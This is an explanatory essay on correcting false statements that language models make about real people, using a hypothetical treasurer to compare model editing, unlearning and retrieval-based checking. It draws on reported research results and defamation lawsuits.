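*Ŵ* is the grid after the edit. *C* summarizes the keys this layer usually receives, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Including it limits the edit's effect on keys that other subjects use. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value the layer gives now, scaled so that the edit closes it exactly.

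To get *k*₁ for Clara, the developer would run short random texts ending in "Clara Venn" through the model and average the keys recorded at the last fragment of each. An algorithm searches for a *v*₁ that makes the model complete a sentence about her with the new answer, while changing its completions of "Clara Venn is a" as little as possible.

The key therefore comes from the words that pick out the subject, and the formula shows what happens when a question uses other words. Suppose "the treasurer of Eastmere" produces a different key, *q*. The edit changes the layer's output for *q* by

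*Ŵq* − *Wq* = *s* × (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁), where *s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*q* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

The number *s* is the share of the edit that reaches the new wording. It is 1 if the two keys are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a toy version, the layer outputs a single number, where +1 stands for "took the bribes" and −1 for "reported the bribes". The edit moves the output for "Clara Venn" from +1 to −1, a change of −2. If the output for "the treasurer of Eastmere" was also +1 and *s* is 0.2, that output changes by only −0.4, to 0.6, which is still closer to "took the bribes".

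Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, changes the grid by

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *K*₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, *R* holds the gaps between the values the developer wants and the current ones, and *C*₀ is a weighted summary of the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of reworded ones, and its score on unrelated facts barely changed. With ROME, which had to make the 10,000 edits one after another, GPT-J gave the new answer to 21.0% of the original questions, and its score on unrelated facts fell nearly to zero. But MEMIT, like ROME, computes its keys from the subject's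 words, so its edits are still tied to people's names even though it can edit more people at once.

### An edit for Clara Venn

Suppose a developer edits the model so that "In the Eastmere bribery case, Clara Venn" leads to "reported the bribes". The formula suggests what would happen to four questions:

| Question | Does it produce the edited key? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "What did Clara Venn do about the bribery?" | Yes | The model answers that she reported it |
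| "Did Clara Venn, the piano teacher, ever make the news?" | Yes | The answer may credit the piano teacher with reporting bribes |
| "What did the treasurer of Eastmere do about the bribery?" | Only if the model recalls Clara early enough | The resident may still read the accusation |
| "Who took the bribes in Eastmere?" | No | The model may still answer "Clara Venn" |

The edit also affects the piano teacher because these models process text from left to right. The numbers computed at "Venn" cannot depend on any later words, including "the piano teacher". If that description came before the name, the key would differ somewhat, though perhaps not enough to avoid the edit.

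The last question is subject to the reversal curse because it starts from the crime and asks for the person. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so a developer would need two edits to change the answer in both. *UniEdit* (2025), a collection of tests for editing methods, includes a check for whether edits also work in reverse. A name filter would block the answer "Clara Venn", so it is useful alongside an edit.

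An edit can also change a reply that never names the person, which an output filter keyed to names would miss. If the resident asks "Did Clara Venn take bribes?", her name activates the edited key while the model processes the question, so the edit can change the reply even if it would have called her only "she".

The developer should probably avoid the most obvious wording for the edit, "Clara Venn did not take bribes," because it could strengthen the link between Clara's name and bribery. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits and questions with and without a "not". Editing methods scored very well when the edit and the question matched, but they also tended to produce the edited answer when only one of the two contained a "not". After the paper corrected for this, their success was very low. Much of what looked like new knowledge was a shortcut from the subject to certain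 words.

### From an edited name to a description

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether an edit about a person still holds when the person is referred to in other ways. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of edits. In one example, the researchers give the musician Prince a new sibling and then ask the model about the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson", his full name, and of "the founder of Paisley Park Records". They counted only edits that had worked for the original wording. They also counted only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so a failure doesn't mean that the model had never connected Prince with his record label.

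When the subject of an edit was referred to by an alias, the edited models answered correctly at least 86.8% of the time in every setting. When the subject was described instead of named, GPT-2 answered correctly 37.7% of the time after ROME edits and 39.1% after MEMIT edits. An edit for "Clara Venn" would thus have a good chance of covering "Clara J. Venn", which a simple name filter misses, but would be much less likely to cover "the founder of the Eastmere chess club".

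RippleEdits also checked facts about the same person that should have stayed the same. Changing Prince's sibling, for example, should not change his mother. GPT-2 got only 37.6% of these facts right after ROME and 39.1% after MEMIT, although it had gotten all of them right before. A correction about the bribery could therefore make a model wrong about Clara's education or career.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on longer chains of facts. If a developer edits a model to name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the model should also give a new answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Each question in the main test took two to four steps, and the researchers edited between one and four of the facts behind it. They counted the model as right if it correctly answered any of three wordings of the question.

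| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled directly | Multi-step questions, answered at once | Multi-step questions, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Written reasoning should help someone in Clara's position, because it puts her name in the text, and her name produces the edited key. It did help here, but even with ROME the score stayed at about half its old level.

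These questions mix edits at different points in the chain. For Clara, the edit belongs at the end, because the model must go from the office to the person and then to the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this case separately on 359 questions. Its example edits GPT-J to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain, then asks which country the tallest building in the world is in. The researchers told the model to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

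| Layers with the edit | Right when the question names the subject | Right when it describes the subject | Similar subjects left alone, in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.7% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 28.1% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 91.6% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

He and colleagues attribute the gap to the order of the layers. The model has to identify the tallest building as the Burj Khalifa before it can use a fact about the Burj Khalifa, and by then it may have passed layer 5, where the edit is. Editing a later layer helps a little but makes the edit more sensitive to wording. Copying the edit into six layers gives the model more chances to use it, and raised the score for descriptions tenfold. It also made the model give the edited answer about similar subjects and produce repetitive text. A model edited this way to say that Clara reported bribes might say the same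 of other officials in her county.

A developer could make another edit with "the treasurer of Eastmere" as the subject. This would be worthwhile for someone who holds a town office, because a chatbot is most likely to describe her that way. But thousands of other combinations of facts can identify her, and the edit would also apply to the next treasurer.

### Editing under realistic conditions

The scores for direct questions also overstate how well the methods work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 ordinary questions, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and used edits to correct the ones a model got wrong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

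The earlier tests gave the model help that no user could give. They fed it the correct words of the answer as it went along, so that an early mistake couldn't lead to others, and they cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time in a test of 3,000 questions on Llama 3. For ROME, the scores fell as follows:

| Conditions | Success |
|---|---|
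| Usual research conditions | 98.5% |
| The prompt also contains instructions, as a real one would | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| A second model judges whether the whole answer is right | 78.3% |
| The answer ends where the model stops by itself | 55.6% |

The last step matters because edited models often keep writing after giving the right answer. One gave the correct name for the first Nobel laureate in physics and then repeated it over and over. Another correctly answered "April 1st" and added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". A model could answer "Clara Venn reported the bribes" and then undo the correction in another sentence about her role.

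*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) found an even larger gap for the MEND method. After 1,000 edits, the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one 51.5% of the time, which counts as a success under the usual score. But it wrote the new fact without also writing the old one only 1.8% of the time.

A company that corrected falsehoods as people reported them would also have to make many edits to the same model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to around 10%, and ROME's success fell to about 0.1%. ROME also destroyed nearly all the unrelated knowledge they checked. The most durable method, a restrained form of ordinary training, kept 40.5% of its edits on average but also seriously damaged unrelated knowledge. Another method, GRACE, left unrelated answers untouched, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

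MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, though no method in the batch tests reached 30% with 1,000 edits. A company could collect complaints and process them together, but Clara would have to wait while the chatbot kept repeating the accusation. Each later batch could also disturb her correction. When the researchers made 100 edits in five batches of 20, success on the first batch dropped sharply as they added the others. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had found a similar decline, though MEMIT forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

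Correcting several falsehoods about the same person may be a special problem. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) points out that researchers usually change only one fact per person, which can hide how edits about the same person disturb each other. Robby Starbuck, who lists 22 false statements in his suit against Google, would need many edits tied to his name.

These experiments all used fairly small open models, and a developer with more resources might do better on its own models. But they help explain why OpenAI told Max Schrems in 2024 that it could not correct his birthdate, even though ROME had been published two years earlier.

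### When no stored accusation exists

Editing methods assume that the model has a fact to replace. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between modifying a fact that the model already holds and injecting one that it lacks. The usual test is to ask for the fact in several wordings and see whether the answer stays the same. Adam Kalai's birthday would fail this test, since DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time. The model tended to produce dates but had no wrong date stored that an edit could replace.

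If the model learned the accusation against Clara from a false blog post, the accusation might come up however the prompt is worded, and the developer could try to overwrite it. If the model makes it up from the words "Venn", "treasurer" and "bribery", there may be nothing to overwrite, but the developer can still add the fact that she reported the bribes. For a birthday, adding the correct fact would probably be enough, because a person has only one, and a model that has learned it can give it instead of guessing.

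Editing a model to store a true statement about someone does not rule out false accusations. A person who reported one bribe could still have taken another. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate new claims that sound plausible but are probably false. When they edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and a collaborator of the surgeon Joseph Lister, though neither claim was in the edit.

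Martin Bernklau's case is harder still because his name is correctly associated with the crimes he reported on. Removing that association would remove his work along with the accusation. To correct the accusation, a developer would have to make the model recall "reported on" in place of "committed" for every trial he covered.

### Training a model to forget someone

Unlearning doesn't need a replacement fact. The developer collects a forget set, made up of questions and answers that the model should no longer get right, and a retain set that it should. Further training then pushes the two in opposite directions. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimizing

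*L* = average of log *M*(*y* | *x*)

over the forget set, where *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*. Since a logarithm has no lower limit, the training never reaches a point where it has done enough, and it can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a loss that levels off:

*L* = (2/β) × average of log(1 + *r*^β)

The push is 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent, where *r* is the answer's probability in the new model divided by its probability in the original, and β is a setting the developer chooses. This factor is 1 at the start, when *r* is 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.18 by the time the answer is ten billion times less likely than before.

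Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refuse*, tried these methods on real people. They wrote 20 questions about each of 2,492 people from Wikipedia and kept the 466 people whose questions Llama 3 answered best. The goal was to make the model forget a tenth of them and remember the rest. The researchers also tried training it to answer "I don't know", and added their own method, which trains it to give a refusal that names the person, beginning "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about".

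To make the model's answer depend on the name, they took questions about other people and swapped in the name of someone on the list. "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" became "What is Darrell Hammond's nationality?", and they replaced the training answer with a refusal to discuss Hammond. In the table, the forget score is the percentage drop in accuracy on people the model should forget. The retain score is the percentage of its original accuracy that the model kept on everyone else.

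| Method | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Meaningless answers | 71 |
| NPO | 33 | 81 |
| "I don't know" | 90 | 61 |
| Refusal by name | 81 | 76 |
| Refusal by name, staying close to the original model's predictions for other people | 94 | 68 |

Refusing by name gave the best balance, but the model still lost between a quarter and a third of its accuracy on people not on the list. Without any training on the retain set, it refused or failed on almost everyone.

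This method builds something close to a name filter into the weights. The training examples teach the model to decide whether to answer from the name alone, so it would presumably also refuse questions about a namesake of Darrell Hammond. The model also withholds everything about the person, true or false. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate harmful information from harmless, and leave this to future work. They did not report a test with questions that describe someone without using the name, which would show whether the training affected more than responses to the name itself. Unlike ChatGPT's filter, the model can refuse a question about one pupil without losing a whole class list, though a refusal can still reveal who has complained.

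### Asking indirectly about a forgotten person

TOFU, a widely used test of unlearning, uses biographies of invented authors. Researchers train a model on the biographies, make it forget some of them, and compare it with a model that was never trained on the forgotten ones. This comparison gives an exact standard for success, but making it for a real person would require retraining the whole model. RWKU, another benchmark, uses famous real people and includes questions designed to draw out what the model was supposed to forget.

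*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for removing biographies that researchers have just added to a model, using the TOFU benchmark. The method scored 0.99 for forgetting, where 1 matches a model that was never trained on the biographies, and left the model's other abilities unchanged at 0.62. NPO, another unlearning method, scored 0.29 for forgetting and 0.55 for other abilities. The paper's method did much less on four singers from the RWKU benchmark. The model's average score for filling in missing words in sentences about them fell from 0.79 to 0.60, and its score for Taylor Swift fell only from 0.90 to 0.80. Facts that appeared thousands of times in pretraining are evidently harder to remove than a few newly added biographies.

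The method first compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on questions about a person with those on questions about other people. The average difference gives a direction that identifies the person. When the activations point strongly in that direction, the software shrinks their component along it and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers then train a small add-on to the weights to make this behavior permanent.

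They tested it on Llama 3.1 with questions that approached the person in various ways, and ran four earlier unlearning methods for comparison. The percentages show how often the questions still recovered information about the person:

| Approach | Before unlearning | After the four earlier methods | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly for a profile | 77% | 55–85% | 13% |
| Using only an alias | 89% | 70–94% | 22% |
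| Using only a description | 70% | 53–86% | 21% |
| Giving a clue about a relation | 79% | 55–91% | 16% |

Two of the earlier methods made it clearly more likely that the information could be recovered from a description of the person. The new method cut such recovery by more than two thirds, the best evidence so far that changing the weights can protect a person even when a question doesn't name them. About one descriptive question in five still recovered the information, as did about a third of questions that told the model to ignore its training or were in other languages.

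A name filter would have caught few of these answers. Before unlearning, the answers to 70% of the descriptive questions revealed something about the person, but only 19% of the answers included one of the person's names.

The method sometimes suppressed other musicians it was not meant to target, and accuracy fell by about four points on two of eight general tests. Its effectiveness also varied between models. In one small DeepSeek model, the person's name still appeared in 46% of answers on average.

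### Removing information and hiding it

ReGLU, one of the earlier methods in that study, stopped the model from printing the person's name without removing the information associated with it, a failure that an ordinary test can miss. After unlearning, the model mentioned the person in only 1.5% of its answers to the standard questions. But across all the indirect approaches, questions recovered information 72% of the time, up from 64% before unlearning. The words most closely associated with the person also became about 13 times more probable at the start of an answer.

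Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar gap by translating the questions. Models from several families that appeared to have forgotten information in one language could still give it in another, and the results varied widely between languages and scripts. They argue that information is still in the model if there is any way to retrieve it.

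Removing data from a model and suppressing it in the output are different aims, as A. Feder Cooper and co-authors argued in 2024. Someone who asks for erasure under the GDPR wants the company to stop holding the data, while someone who complains of defamation cares about what other people read. If no question ever brings out the accusation against Clara, what remains in the weights makes little difference to her reputation. But suppression has to work for every way of asking, and these tests suggest that it often works only for the ones the developers had in mind.

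Removing what the model has stored about a person also doesn't guarantee that it will stop producing falsehoods about them. Suppose a developer managed to remove every article about the Eastmere bribery case. A resident could still ask whether the treasurer had taken bribes, and the model could still guess "yes". If Clara's name became unfamiliar to the model, it might decline to answer, which would help her. If the name stayed familiar and only the facts were removed, the model would have lost the articles that credited her with reporting the crime, and might be more likely to invent something. TOFU and RWKU measure how well a model forgets what it learned, so they can't show which of these would happen with a falsehood that the model made up.

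### Starting again with each model

An edit changes particular weights, so it can't be reused in a model with different ones. The next version has its own *W*, keys and summary *C*, so the company would have to recompute every correction and check that it worked. Unlearning requires a new round of training for each version. Liu and colleagues needed one to two hours on two graphics processors for a model with eight billion weights. That is little computation for one model, but leading chatbots are far larger, and each run would also need new tests for damage. A name filter needs none of this work because its list is stored outside the model.

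If the new model trains on the same articles, it may learn the same wrong connection. A developer could add accurate text about Clara to the training collection, so that later models could learn what she did. That would last longer than an edit, but it wouldn't help until the next model came out. Even then, a few accurate pages might not prevent an error that Kalai and colleagues expect for rarely mentioned facts. Other companies would have to do the same with their own models, and anyone who had already downloaded an open model would keep the uncorrected copy.

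The best scores on descriptive questions in RippleEdits came from a method that leaves the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact into the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asked the question. GPT-3 answered between 66% and 91% of these questions correctly, depending on the set of facts, compared with less than 40% for GPT-2 after ROME or MEMIT. That comparison isn't fair because the models differ greatly in size, but the prompt also did better than ROME on average on models that received both treatments. Zhong and colleagues likewise got much better results by keeping the corrected facts in a separate store and having the model check its answers against them. For Clara, one sentence in that store about what she did would be enough, provided the software could tell when a question was about her.

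## Answering from retrieved documents

Putting a corrected fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights, but someone had to write the fact down first. In Clara Venn's case, the local newspaper has already done so. With retrieval grounding, the model searches for documents, such as the newspaper's article, and answers from them instead of from memory. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, and so do Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results.

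### From the question to the answer

Products differ in the details, but they usually go through five steps:

1. **Rewriting.** A model turns the question into search queries and fills in what the conversation has already established. "Did she take bribes?" might become "Clara Venn Eastmere treasurer bribery".
2. **Searching.** A search engine finds pages that match the queries in wording, meaning or both.
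3. **Selecting.** Software splits the pages into passages, ranks them and keeps the best few.
4. **Writing.** The model receives these passages with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
5. **Citing.** The product attaches links to the pages it used.

Searches that match words give more weight to rare ones. A common weight for a word is log₂(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. The same measure, in bits, shows how much a fact narrows down a person's identity. If a million pages out of a billion contain "treasurer" and a thousand contain "Eastmere", their weights are about 10 and 20 bits. A page with both words will rank far above a page about treasurers in general.

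Errors can enter at every step, and at the writing step they can come from the model's memory. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, and the model uses them together with the passages to compute each word. Telling it to use only the passages makes inventions less likely but does not rule them out.

### Why a description is enough

"The treasurer of Eastmere" gets past a name filter and may not activate an edit tied to Clara's name, but it works well as a search query. The town's website lists Clara as treasurer, and the newspaper reports what she did and names her. When both pages are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall either connection.

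How the answer refers to her also matters less. "She reported the bribes" is as accurate as "Clara Venn reported the bribes", so the company needs no list of protected people and no file of facts about them. It would have to remove any name filter for Clara, though, because the filter would halt the accurate answer too.

Corrections can also spread without any work by the AI companies. If the newspaper corrects an article, every product that reads the page gets the new text once its search engine revisits the page. The correction also remains available to the next model, whereas an edit to the current model's weights does not carry over. But the correction has no effect on a product that answers without searching.

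### The Holmen complaint

The best-known case in which search seems to have stopped a falsehood involves Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that he asked ChatGPT about himself, and that the answer also included claims that he had tried to kill a third child and received a 21-year sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Anyone who knew the family would have recognized him from those details even without his name.

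By the time noyb filed its complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had started to search the web when users asked who someone was, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb was asking a regulator to fine OpenAI, so it had no reason to exaggerate the improvement. Search is the likely cause, but OpenAI had also updated the model, and nobody seems to have tested the new version with search turned off.

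noyb objects that the false data may still be in the model. This matters in practice as well as in law, because any answer that skips the search could bring the accusation back. Suppose a chatbot searches before a share *s* of its answers about someone, and the accusation appears in a fraction *g* of the answers with search and a fraction *m* of those without. The overall rate is

*sg* + (1 − *s*)*m*

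Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of answers use a search (*s* = 0.9), and that the accusation appears in 1% of those answers (*g* = 0.01) and 20% of the rest (*m* = 0.2). The accusation then appears in 2.9% of all answers, and more than two thirds of those accusations come from answers given without a search. If ChatGPT searches mainly when a user asks who someone is, it could easily answer a question about "the treasurer" without searching.

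Because of Holmen's complaint, a search for his name will also find news reports that put it next to the word "murderer". Most readers would understand that the story was false, but a model could still repeat it as fact. Copilot, which also used search, described Martin Bernklau as the criminal in court reports that he had written.

### How much search improves biographies

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, compared chatbots with and without search on 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. They gave each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Human annotators then split every answer into short statements, each with one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. An answer's score is

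supported statements / all statements in the answer

and a system's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answered. Irrelevant statements count against it. The last column of this table leaves them out and shows what share of the relevant statements Wikipedia did not support:

| System | Prompts declined | FActScore | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no search | 0.5% | 42.5% | 51% |
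| ChatGPT, no search | 14.2% | 58.3% | 35% |
| PerplexityAI, with search | 9.3% | 71.5% | 15% |

PerplexityAI's FActScore understates how useful search was. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the question, which lowered its score, but it made far fewer unsupported statements about the person than ChatGPT did. Unsupported statements matter more for someone in Clara's position, although copied text about somebody else can also harm her if a reader thinks it is about her.

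All these systems are obsolete, and error rates have since fallen considerably. In OpenAI's 2025 results with browsing on, error rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%, and gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of that generation, was at the low end. With browsing off, its error rate was 3.7% and the worst of seven models reached 37.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. If errors are independent, about two thirds of thirty-claim biographies would contain at least one falsehood at a rate of 3.7%, compared with about a quarter at 1.0%.

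However, search doesn't make a weak model reliable. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers real conversations on all subjects. In these conversations, gpt-5-thinking made at least one major false claim in 4.8% of its answers, compared with 22.0% for o3, the model it replaced. Both models could search, so most of that difference must come from how well they used what they found or what they did when they found nothing.

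These tests also favor people with many pages about them. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. Earlier studies of short questions had found that search largely removed this disadvantage, but PerplexityAI's score still fell by half. Even the least-mentioned people in the test had Wikipedia pages, and Clara almost certainly doesn't have one.

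### Pages about two people

A search for a name can return pages about everyone who has it. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran and aerospace educator. Jeffrey Battle, with two letters swapped, belonged to the "Portland Seven". Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* says this group of Americans tried to join the Taliban after the September 11 attacks. Microsoft's Bing joined descriptions of the two men with the word "however", as if they were one person. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) quotes the summary, which introduced "Jeffrey Battle, also known as The Aerospace Professor" and went on, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison".

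A name filter with "Jeffery Battle" on its list would have missed the summary, which used the other man's spelling. If the list had included both spellings, the filter would have blocked true reports about the other man's conviction. And if the summary had called the educator only "The Aerospace Professor", a nickname that identifies him better than his name does, the filter would not have caught it.

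Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023, seeking permanent removal of the false information. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland never considered whether the summary was defamatory. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in 2003, and the terms of service required private arbitration of disputes, including those about Bing and Copilot, so the judge put the case on hold and sent it to arbitration. Other people who want to challenge what a chatbot writes about them may also have given up the right to sue by opening an account for another service, such as email.

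*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows that FActScore can miss this kind of error. Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and one a swimmer. A system that searched before writing a biography combined them into one man and still scored 100%. FActScore checks each statement separately, and Wikipedia supported every one. A summary could pass in the same way if it gave Clara Venn the treasurer a career as a piano teacher, or gave the piano teacher a part in a bribery case.

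To avoid this, the software has to sort the passages by person before the model writes, which is an entity linking problem. The chatbot could also ask which Clara Venn the user means. Describing a person can be safer than naming them, because a search for "treasurer of Eastmere" is unlikely to return pages about the piano teacher, while a search for "Clara Venn" probably will.

### The right page and the wrong role

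A model can misread the retrieved pages even when they are all about the right person. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single sentence on Wikipedia. One answer, for instance, described the baseball player Eric Hacker as his league's Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Only one of the 30 came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia, but the annotators used Wikipedia as their standard, so they would have missed most of its errors.

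James Keene's lawsuit against Google concerns much worse mistakes. Keene is an author and former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatized how he befriended a suspected serial killer in prison. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the complaint he filed in October 2026. He alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview stated that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia", and that Google then stated that the sentence was for the murders of three women. According to the complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

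The man Keene befriended is serving a life sentence, so the model may have found pages about the right case and attributed that man's sentence to Keene. A model could make the same kind of mistake about Clara if it retrieves an article that names her, the contractor and the officials who took his money.

Keene says he complained to Google twice that May and again after June 27, and that the company privately apologized for an unknown error. The complaint lists four further statements from 2026:

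| Date | Alleged statement about Keene |
|---|---|
| June 15 | "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina." |
| July 8 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| September 27 | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| September 28 | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

According to the complaint, Keene never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. A claim filter with an entry for the life sentence would have caught the June statement but missed the other three. The June statement refers to Keene only as "he", so a name filter would have caught it only if his name appeared elsewhere in the overview.

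In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Google had argued that AI Overviews are starting points for research and carry a warning about mistakes. The judge found that the parties disagreed about whether a warning had appeared, a dispute he could not settle at that stage. Keene still has to prove his allegations and actual malice.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over an AI Overview that allegedly claimed the state's attorney general had sued the company. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) notes that the attorney general had sued several other solar companies, but Wolf River was not a defendant. Some of the overviews also named four of the company's officers, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, and the complaint says that none of the linked sites reported such a lawsuit against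 the company. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers canceled contracts. The links may have made matters worse by making the claim look well sourced.

### Checking the answer against its sources

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary order against Google over falsehoods about two local publishers in an AI Overview. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2026), the summary came up when users looked for the companies and followed a prompt from Google to add "scam" to the search. It linked the publishers to scams, but Search Engine Journal reports that none of the sources cited in the overview contained that connection.

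The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and rejected the argument that readers could check the links. The law firm Keystone Law reports evidence that very few people click on them, and says the court drew a comparison with newspapers, which are responsible for a misleading headline even if the article below it is accurate. The court also thought it reasonable to expect Google to check automatically whether the linked pages supported the summary. The ruling is preliminary, it concerns companies, and Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. But the automatic check the court described would be useful for individuals too.

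Such a check tests whether a retrieved passage implies the answer, whereas the entailment test in a claim filter tests whether the answer implies a known falsehood. Suppose the newspaper passage reads, "Clara Venn, the treasurer, told police that a contractor was paying town officials."

| Sentence in the draft answer | Does the passage support it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "She reported the bribes." | Yes | The resident reads it |
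| "She took the bribes." | No | The software removes it |
| "The treasurer later pleaded guilty." | No | The software removes it |
| "She has been treasurer since 2015." | No, though it is true | The software removes it |

This check doesn't need a list of known falsehoods or of people who have complained, so it could stop an accusation that nobody has reported yet. The software still has to connect "she" with Clara, but only within one answer and a few passages.

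The check will approve the merged biography of the two Battles unless it tests whether the passages are about the same man. It also removes true statements that the passages leave out, such as the year Clara took office. The company could reduce that loss by running another search for each unsupported sentence, which would take more time and computing.

### When there is no page

Most private people have never been in a newspaper. A search for one of them may return only pages about namesakes, or pages about the town and the crime in the question that never mention the person. The model may then combine the question, this loosely related text and its own memory into an answer.

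Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* describes *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man's lawsuit over sex crime accusations in an AI Overview. He says the accusations appeared nowhere else on the web. If so, there was no page for anyone to correct, and only Google could fix the problem.

A person could publish their own page. If Clara put a short account of the bribery case on the town's website, a search for "Eastmere treasurer bribery" would probably find it. But someone with no public role may not want a page about themselves, especially one that denies a crime only a chatbot has accused them of. The denial would show the accusation to people who had never seen it.

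### When the page is false

A grounded model can accurately repeat a page that is wrong. If a blog post accuses Clara and the newspaper article is behind a paywall, the blog post may be the only account the model receives. The answer will match its source and pass the automatic check. Clara would have to get the blogger to correct the post, as she would have before chatbots existed.

Even if a search engine delists the post for searches of Clara's name, a chatbot may still find it. If the chatbot rewrites the resident's question, "Did Clara Venn take bribes?", as "Eastmere treasurer bribery", the search may return the post. A company could prevent this by keeping the name in every query and using a search service that applies delistings.

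Some pages contain falsehoods because of earlier AI errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024) discusses a nonexistent scholarly article that a misinformation expert cited in a court declaration and Google's AI Overview then treated as real. The same blog had discussed the invented citation the week before. It's unclear which page the overview relied on, but any page that exposes a falsehood also contains it, and a model that misses the word "nonexistent" can repeat it.

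### Declining when sources are thin or disagree

When the search finds too little, the chatbot can decline to answer. Here is how a cautious product might respond to a question about whether Eastmere's treasurer took bribes:

| What the search finds | Answer |
|---|---|
| The newspaper article | She reported the bribes, with a link |
| The article and the blog post that accuses her | The newspaper credits her with reporting the bribes, and no reliable source supports an accusation |
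| Only pages about the piano teacher | No information about the treasurer |
| Nothing | No information about the treasurer |

How sure the model should be before it answers depends on what a mistake would cost. Let a correct statement be worth *B* and a false one cost *H*, while saying nothing is worth 0. If the statement is true with probability *p*, making it is worthwhile only when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

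*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a false claim about Clara's degree does about as much harm as a true one does good, the model should make the claim whenever it is more likely true than false. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should be more than 99% sure before making it. A developer could set a much stricter standard for accusations than for other claims, and the chatbot could leave out a doubtful accusation instead of refusing the whole question. This works only if the model's estimate of *p* is reliable. If the model misreads a newspaper article and is confident in its reading, the false accusation would still meet the standard.

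Few studies have measured what people lose when a chatbot declines to answer, but the 2023 biographies give a rough idea. PerplexityAI declined 17 of the 183 prompts, ChatGPT 26 and InstructGPT one. Everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page, so a system that searched well could have written something about all of them.

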